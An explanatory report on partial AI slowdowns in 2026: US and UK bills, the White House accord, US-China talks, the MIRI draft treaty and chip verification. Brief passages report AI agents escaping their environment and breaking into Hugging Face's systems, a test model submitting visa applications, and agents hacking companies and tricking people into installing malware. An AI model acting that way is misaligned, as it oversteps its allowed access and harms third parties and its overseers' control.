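# Partial AI slowdowns: steps toward a global halt or substitutes for one

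## Partial slowdowns and a global halt

A partial AI slowdown is a measure that slows or limits the development of the most capable AI systems but covers only some countries, some inputs or some period of time. Many people who debate such measures want a global halt, which is a verified international stop to the development of more capable AI, lasting until agreed conditions are met. Most of them doubt that governments will agree to a halt soon, so they have to decide whether to back a partial slowdown in the meantime. Some expect a partial slowdown to make a halt more likely later, while others expect it to use up the political will that a halt would need.

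### What there is to slow down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work. It takes very large amounts of compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centers supply. Compute is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. In a training run, a company passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The size of the run is the total number of FLOP it takes.

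Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The run would use 10^5 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Large numbers of AI chips, such as 100,000, are very hard to hide, which gives governments a way to limit AI development. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier research, training and everyday use all rely on compute from one very specific supply chain. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself. He also notes that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips, and that as algorithms improve, any compute that escapes a limit can do more.

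Partial slowdowns come in three main kinds:

- A national moratorium forbids some class of frontier development in one country. Example: a US law against training any model more capable than today's best.
- Licensing lets a company proceed only with a regulator's permission. Example: an agency, on the pattern of the one that approves medicines, that must clear each new frontier model.
- A compute cap sets a legal ceiling on the compute used in a training run, by a company or in a country. Example: no training run above 10^26 FLOP.

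Real proposals combine these. A moratorium has to define which models it covers, and a compute threshold is the easiest definition to write down.

### Halt, pause and pacing

The word "pause" has caused much confusion in this debate. Ordinarily, it means that development stops for some months and then resumes. But in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, the activist Holly Elmore defined the pause she was campaigning for as indefinite and global, which is much closer to a halt.

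Pacing, a newer term, means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. The term spread in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing. In practice, the two can overlap. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes forecasts of AI development, lists a temporary stop as the simplest form of pacing. Another option would let training continue but require companies to use, say, 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, leaving less for building the next model.

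The time a measure can gain depends heavily on who takes part. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped alone, so a US slowdown would gain about a year at most unless China also held back. It thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

### Why some people want a halt, and why it looks out of reach

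The argument for a halt is that safety research takes time, and developers who reach one stage of AI without enough time to make the next one safe may lose control of what they build. With superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks), that could mean human extinction. Carlsmith thinks people who accept that such scenarios are realistic but oppose any restraint effectively have no plan for them. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, between 10% and 90% if such AI came relatively soon. If it were up to him, the world would pause at once, including chip production and algorithmic research, possibly for decades. He held this view against his financial interest, as he is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic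 and OpenAI.

The obstacle to a global halt is that no body can make states slow down together. A national government can make its own companies do so, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about that. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for a coordinated slowdown. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Amodei singled out Chinese cooperation as a difficulty. The same month, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic". An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

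Commentators often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Axios did so in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Carlsmith thinks this framing may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes and humanity survives, the resulting world is somewhere between the one you want and the one your rival wants. You should rush if your rival does, but if your rival holds back, the better choice depends on how bad a rival-led world would be. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a world led by your side 1, a world led by the rival v, and the compromise is halfway between the last two. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and joint restraint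 is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, so restraint is better whenever v is above roughly 0.11.

So on these numbers, a government that sees even a little value in surviving under its rival's lead should hold back, provided it believes in the risk and trusts the rival to hold back too. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the risk will rush regardless. But a smaller measure might conceivably change a government's trust or belief, and much of the hope for partial slowdowns depends on that.

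### The two claims

Both claims are about one quantity, the chance that a global halt comes about. A partial slowdown is a stepping stone if

P(halt, given the measure) > P(halt, without the measure)

and a substitute if the inequality runs the other way.

The AI Futures Project argues that partial slowdowns are a step toward a global halt. It expects early pacing to set a precedent that makes later pacing easier and to teach officials and auditors how to do it competently, so it wants the US government to try a moderate version now. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay by a supporter of a global ban, adds that any ban needs regulators who know which companies can build advanced systems, so some form of monitoring has to come first.

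The same essay also raises the opposite worry, which it calls "regulation fatigue". Once some rules exist, politicians can ask why they need more. Karnofsky describes another way a partial measure could weaken support for further limits. A limited ban ends, nothing terrible has happened, and the public concludes that its advocates raised a false alarm. Support could also weaken under managed acceleration, in which governments supervise frontier development but let it continue at speed. Officials used to supervising an industry may have little desire to stop it.

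It is also quite possible that a measure is neither a step toward a global halt nor a substitute for one. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* briefly reviews the research on whether small changes lead to large ones, with inconclusive results. Strict rules have followed weak ones in some cases but not in others. Even where they did, a shift in public attitudes could have produced both, in which case the weak rules contributed nothing. A halt might also depend mostly on events that laws don't control, such as a serious accident.

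"Without the measure" can mean that no law passes at all, or that the same campaigners spend the same years pushing for a full halt. The first comparison is fairly easy to picture, while the second holds the measure to a higher standard. The second doesn't always apply, since publicly supporting a modest bill takes an organization very little effort and may not displace any other work.

A substitute for a halt, meaning a measure that makes one less likely, can still be worth having if it makes development without a halt safer. In an invented example, the chance of a halt is 10%, and the risk of catastrophe is 5% with a halt and 30% without one, so the overall risk is 27.5%. If a law cuts the chance of a halt to 5% but lowers the risk without one to 27%, the overall risk falls to about 25.9%. If the law lowers the risk without a halt only to 29%, the overall risk rises slightly, to about 27.8%.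 The less likely a halt is to begin with, the less harm a substitute can do by reducing that chance, and people who disagree about partial measures are sometimes disagreeing about how likely a halt is.

### How the dispute began

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all key actors, and to be imposed by governments if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, while policymakers sped up work on new regulators and on systems for tracking large pools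 of compute. This was already stepping-stone reasoning, since the short pause was meant to produce the institutions for longer control, but the labs did not pause.

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI on the Effective Altruism Forum. Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, opened it by complaining that there is little point in agreeing or disagreeing with a policy that has no details. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, later sorted the positions into five: a simple six-month pause, a pause timed for just before dangerous systems arrive, a pause until a regulator is ready, a total stop, and no pause. Nobody defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for one.

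Alexander gives two main reasons why they disliked it. First, chips would keep improving during the six months, leaving companies with an overhang of unused capacity that would let progress jump once the limit ended. Second, the most careful companies and countries would obey the limit while others caught up.

One participant rated a list of scenarios by their effects on the time left before dangerous systems, the time spent close to them, the caution of the leading labs, and those labs' willingness to coordinate. The participant rated a strong global treaty as great and a US moratorium starting in 2023 as bad. A short moratorium would delay dangerous AI slightly, then give way to faster progress, with more leading labs, more of them abroad and less careful. During a long one, labs outside its reach would eventually take the lead. The participant made an exception for a short moratorium followed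 by a strong policy regime. The predicted harm from a short moratorium therefore depends on nothing replacing it when it ends, and nobody knew whether that would happen. The same participant observed that some kinds of slowing make similar slowing more likely later and others make it less likely, but did not work out which were which.

Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett warned of supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent, such as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. Advocates of a halt hope for something fairly close to the outcome he feared.

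Later that year, Karnofsky compared two designs. He guessed that an open-ended moratorium on the largest training runs, passed by the US Congress with broad public support, would probably be good even with weak enforcement and no foreign partners, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat. He guessed that a pause by executive order, unevenly enforced and likely to end with the next change of government, would be bad. He had very low confidence in the first guess and not much in the second. Both measures are national and neither restricts chips or algorithms, yet he expected them to have opposite effects. If he is even roughly right, there is no general answer to whether partial slowdowns are good.

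By 2025 some campaigners had stopped asking for a pause of fixed length. The Future of Life Institute's statement that year, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as on the 2023 letter. Online signatures gathered years apart are poor evidence of public opinion, but the larger demand evidently did not deter people from signing.

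### An end state or a tactic

People who want to slow AI down can have two different goals. Some want a permanent moratorium, in which the great powers agree that nobody will build superintelligence. This requires strict enforcement with at least an implied threat of force, a real loss of national sovereignty, and an institution that can adapt when someone finds a way to build AI with far less compute. Others want to gain time to make AI safe or to set up better governance. A single country can start on that alone, with tools that regulators already use, and each added restriction helps a little even if many gaps remain.

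A partial slowdown can lead to a global halt, but it doesn't do so automatically. A safety rule that happens to slow companies down does not by itself create an inspectorate that a foreign government would trust. Someone has to set up the inspectorate separately or write the rule so that it creates one.

For anyone judging or designing a particular measure, then, the work is to trace what the measure would change. The questions build on one another, and they are best taken in this order:

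1. What does the measure leave behind that a halt could use, such as inspectors, records of chips, tested methods of verification or legal powers?
2. What does it do to public demand for a halt?
3. Which companies and agencies acquire an interest in keeping development going under the new rules?
4. How do rival countries respond, and how much development moves to them?
5. What builds up while the limit lasts, in chips, algorithms and money, and what happens to it if the limit ends?
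6. Can governments tighten the measure later, and is tightening it easier than loosening it?

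## The measures proposed or in force in 2026

As of December 2026, the bans and moratoria that would slow frontier AI exist only as bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament. The measures in force let governments test models and sometimes delay their release, but they don't limit how fast a company may build new models.

### Moratoria and bans

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop the construction of AI data centers in the United States. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office called it a reasonable pause to the development of AI. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, restricts only buildings and equipment. Nobody could start or continue building an AI data center, or upgrade an existing one, but companies could keep training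 more capable models in the ones they already have.

A site counts as an AI data center if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the sponsors don't define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack. If each chip takes about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 megawatts can power roughly 10,000 chips, a tenth of the cluster in the earlier training-run example. The sponsors don't define upgrading either, but their definition of a data center includes the server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade.

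The moratorium has no end date. It lasts until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions, and one of those laws has to end it expressly. The conditions are:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before companies release them, checking that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Government policies prevent job losses from AI, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate.
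- Any data center built afterwards has the consent of nearby communities, creates union jobs, takes no subsidy, and neither raises electricity bills nor harms the environment.

Only the first condition concerns dangerous AI systems, and it applies to their release. A company that kept its most capable model for internal use could apparently avoid the review. A later majority in Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

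The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce, from the day it became law, to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for other large-scale AI use, to any country without comparable laws. This ban would outlast the US moratorium and end for each country only when it passed such laws. "Comparable" could be hard to apply. For example, a government might require approval of every frontier model but have no rule on union jobs in data centers, and the Secretary would presumably have to decide whether that was enough. The bill includes no duty to negotiate with other countries, so its only international element is this pressure on them to legislate.

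The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could use subpoenas and inspections to check them. The reports would have to include information on water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, but not on how many chips a site has or what anyone trains there.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported nine Democratic co-sponsors. In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027.

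The same deadline applies to a second bill, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward in September 2026. It targets AI systems directly. In the summary that Sanders and Casar published as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the main provisions are:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models
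- a US policy of seeking international agreements, working with allies and using tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The superintelligence ban may cover far more than systems that exceed humans at nearly everything. Under one of the bill's two definitions, a system is superintelligent if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. That standard may be even lower than OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Depending on how a court read "a broad range", the ban could apply to products already on sale. The other definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

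How long the pause lasted would depend on the executive branch. The summary sets no deadline for setting up the agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010 and took even longer to write its main mortgage rules. A president could end the pause quickly by rushing out weak rules, or prolong it for years by delaying them.

The agency would have cabinet rank. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown. Companies that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Nothing in the summary makes the US ban depend on other countries joining.

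Also in September, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, and would create powers to monitor and control AI work. The aim stated in its opening clause is to prevent such development within the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, says the aim is to prevent it in the UK and beyond. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which the government does not sponsor. Such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them. According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), lawmakers often propose them to raise awareness.

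### Government supervision

The Trump administration has preferred to examine models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before the public. CGTN (2026) reported that the order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse, also voluntary for industry, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

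The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covers both episodes. In October the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

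The arrangement differs from licensing under a statute, where a company can read what it has to prove and usually appeal a refusal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell which tests a model has to pass. The administration can also drop or tighten the arrangement without asking Congress. Export controls on a finished model don't stop the company from training a successor in the meantime.

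On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord's title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks. Each company should have:

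1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an external auditor who assesses them independently
4. a committee of independent board members who receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no limit on training. When an auditor finds a fault, the signatories have committed to fix it but not to stop. The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also backed a rapid expansion of data centers that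 day, and supervision combined with faster building is close to the definition of managed acceleration.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for auditors to finish an audit.

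A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks at its first meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force is also building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar incidents. Its first case was a test model at Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

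Unlike the accord, some existing laws bind frontier developers, and their coverage depends on how much compute was used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to test the model for dangers, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

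The training run in the earlier example used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. It would cross the European threshold on its third day and the American one on its 29th, and could then continue to the end. So these thresholds do not cap compute, although a legislature that wanted a cap could reuse the definitions and reporting requirements. The lead sponsors of three state laws went further than those laws in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September, by supporting coordinated pacing. They cited reports of AI agents that had hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

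### Calls for pacing

Anthropic once promised to pause on its own in some circumstances if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. Since then, companies have mostly called for slowing down together, as in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* and OpenAI's proposal for an international body, both from June. In the findings of the data center bill, the sponsors quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

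There has been at least one exception. Axios reported in September that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra that month.

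The best-known call for pacing is still the employees' statement of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi covered it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Pachocki signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company. The signatories were concerned that automated AI development, in which AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, might speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. They argued that society may need the option to gain time, that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody yet has the means to deliberately slow all frontier development.

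The signatories asked only that the US government back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to use the tools. As The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the text does not call for a stop or a pause. It also has no deadline, no threshold at which pacing should begin, and no promise by the signatories or their employers.

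The wording divided people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a supporter of a global ban, criticised it, while Zvi endorsed the statement and replied to him. The text could be signed both by people who want a global halt immediately, since a halt needs the same tools, and by people who expect never to need those tools. That probably helps explain why the statement gathered so many signatures, and it makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any actual slowdown.

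The companies' leaders were involved as well as their staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, Axios reported. Some politicians have also endorsed the statement. Representative Josh Gottheimer did so on 4 August in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), but he also demanded mandatory AI rules, which the signatories had not done.

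### Talks between the United States and China

The international effort that the signatories wanted would need China, and the US and Chinese governments began formal talks on AI in 2026. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese version uses "AI".

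In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command of the technology. A shared view of how to test models could help a later agreement, since each government would need some way to judge the other's models. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had been reluctant in September even to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

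Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying it to "any military decisions" at one point and to major military operations, a much smaller set, at another. In the same interview he argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for US companies to keep their technological lead. He added that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while they develop their own.

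The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but none of this restricts the training of frontier models.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | Who has to comply | What it limits | What ends it | Link to an international agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US bill) | Builders and owners of AI data centers; hardware exporters | Construction and upgrades; exports of AI hardware | Laws that meet the listed conditions and expressly end the moratorium; for exports, comparable laws in the receiving country | None, but the export clause presses other countries to legislate |
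| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill): ban | Everyone | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Repeal | US policy of seeking agreements |
| The same bill: pause | Developers of advanced AI | Advanced AI development | A working agency with rules and model reviews | US policy of seeking agreements |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK bill) | Developers and operators in the UK | Development, deployment and operation of superintelligence | Repeal | Aim of prevention beyond the UK |
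| Early access to models and export controls (US, in force) | Companies that release frontier models | In practice, the timing of releases | A decision by the administration | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (in force, voluntary) | Six signatory companies | Nothing directly; commits them to controls and audits | Companies can stop complying at any time | None |
| Compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law | Developers above 10^25 FLOP (EU) or 10^26 FLOP (the two states) | Nothing directly; adds duties such as testing or reporting | Repeal or amendment | None beyond the EU's own member states |
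| "Pacing the Frontier" (statement) | Nobody | Nothing | Does not apply | Request for an international effort to build pacing tools |
| US-China dialogue and military agreement | The two governments | Military decisions without human involvement | Either government's withdrawal | Bilateral, with no commitment to slow AI |

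## What a halt requires and which parts a partial measure can supply

None of the measures proposed or in force in 2026 would bring about a global halt by itself, but some could supply parts that a halt needs. The easiest way to tell which is to work backwards from a complete design for a halt. The most detailed so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) Technical Governance Team published in November 2025.

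### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition that, the authors hope, nearly every country would join. Members would accept limits on training, chips and research:

- No training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and a smaller run needs none. Anyone who trains an existing model further may use at most 10^23 FLOP.
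- Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit for comparing AI hardware. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments have 120 days to find these groups and bring them into such facilities.
- Governments ban or monitor research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, that would let developers train it outside the declared sites, or that would produce better AI chips.

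In practice, 10^24 FLOP is about a month's work for 1,000 H100s. Each can do 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft takes as its standard. If training achieves 40% of that, the sum is:

1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (4.0 × 10^17) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Scher and colleagues give 11.7 days, because they assume a faster 8-bit format and 50% use. Either way, the limit is far below what frontier models use. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach it in about seven hours, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the draft allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, and also want to restrict research, because algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds every year.

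An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and once the Council agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory. The proposal is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it.

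The authors list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments would also gain powers over computing and research that an authoritarian could abuse, although the authors think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of that kind. They accept that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist yet, and they sketch stages that could lead up to the agreement, starting with joint declarations, some information sharing and early research on verification.

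### The capacity to halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build what MIRI calls an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure they would need to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They want this done before anyone decides to use it, and they argue that people who disagree about whether to halt can still agree that humanity should be able to. According to MIRI's *Summary* of April 2026, building it could take years.

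Some historical evidence supports preparing early. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, studied the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the Covid-19 pandemic. They concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it can draw on existing institutions, experts and monitoring. Three cases are not many, but timing is another reason to prepare early. Governments might be willing to act for only a few months after an AI accident, and the MIRI draft allows 120 days just for the first register of chips.

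An Off Switch could also delay a halt, because a government that believes it can stop at any time has less reason to stop now. Scher and colleagues themselves warn against waiting, since nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities.

No one has a detailed design for a switch that could halt AI development. Barnett and Scher list the design as an open research question, along with whether a US president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. They also ask whether a switch that worked only inside the United States could serve as a first version. A partial slowdown passed by Congress could supply at most that first version.

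### The parts of a halt

A halt on the MIRI model needs at least these six parts:

1. a legal definition of what is banned, such as training above a certain number of FLOP
2. a register of chips that shows how many there are, where they are and who owns them
3. inspectors with the right to enter the sites
4. ways to check what the chips are doing
5. control of chip supply, so that new chips go only to registered sites
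6. a body that decides, which can change the limits, grant exceptions and order a stop.

It also needs limits on research, but none of the partial measures considered here would help with those.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Seven include a register of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and only two include licences for developers or users. Designers of a halt rely mostly on hardware controls, which a licensing law might not include.

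A legislature can write the definition and create the deciding body in one law. The other four parts take staff, engineering and time, and some are much closer to ready than others.

### Finding and counting the chips

A register begins with declarations by the owners, and the difficulty is in checking them. A location check could work like this:

1. Everyone who owns a large group of chips reports the serial numbers and the address.
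2. Officials compare these reports with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. A chip that someone bought but nobody declared is a reason to investigate.
3. A computer at a known place sends a random number to a declared chip, which signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.
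4. An auditor directs a live video tour of the site, or an inspector goes there.

All of these except the third can use existing technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections and auditor-directed tours as relatively established. The third requires firmware that tracks a chip's location, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that chips did not yet have it. Owners could refuse to install such firmware, and a determined state could probably defeat it.

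New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record most new AI chips as they leave. The main complication is China's growing chip industry, which will probably be a larger one in a few years.

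The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, having looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. At 1,000 chips per site, there could be 1,000 hidden sites, each able to exceed the draft's training limit in roughly a month if its chips were as fast as H100s.

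Satellites help detect only large data centers. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely here on a single test, in which a program searching satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and none below.

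So the draft sets its limit at a scale that foreign governments can't reliably monitor from outside. A government searching its own territory can do much better, because it has sales records, police powers and the right to question technicians, but its rival can't be sure it searched honestly. If algorithms keep improving at the cited rate, the problem will get worse, because after two years about 110 chips could do in a month what takes 1,000 now.

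### Inspectors at the sites

On-site inspection is the most familiar method. Inspectors count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and trace the cables to see which chips work together. Then they leave seals and cameras that would reveal later changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work at nuclear sites, using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide, according to figures cited by Scher and colleagues.

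*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits are not yet feasible. They would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

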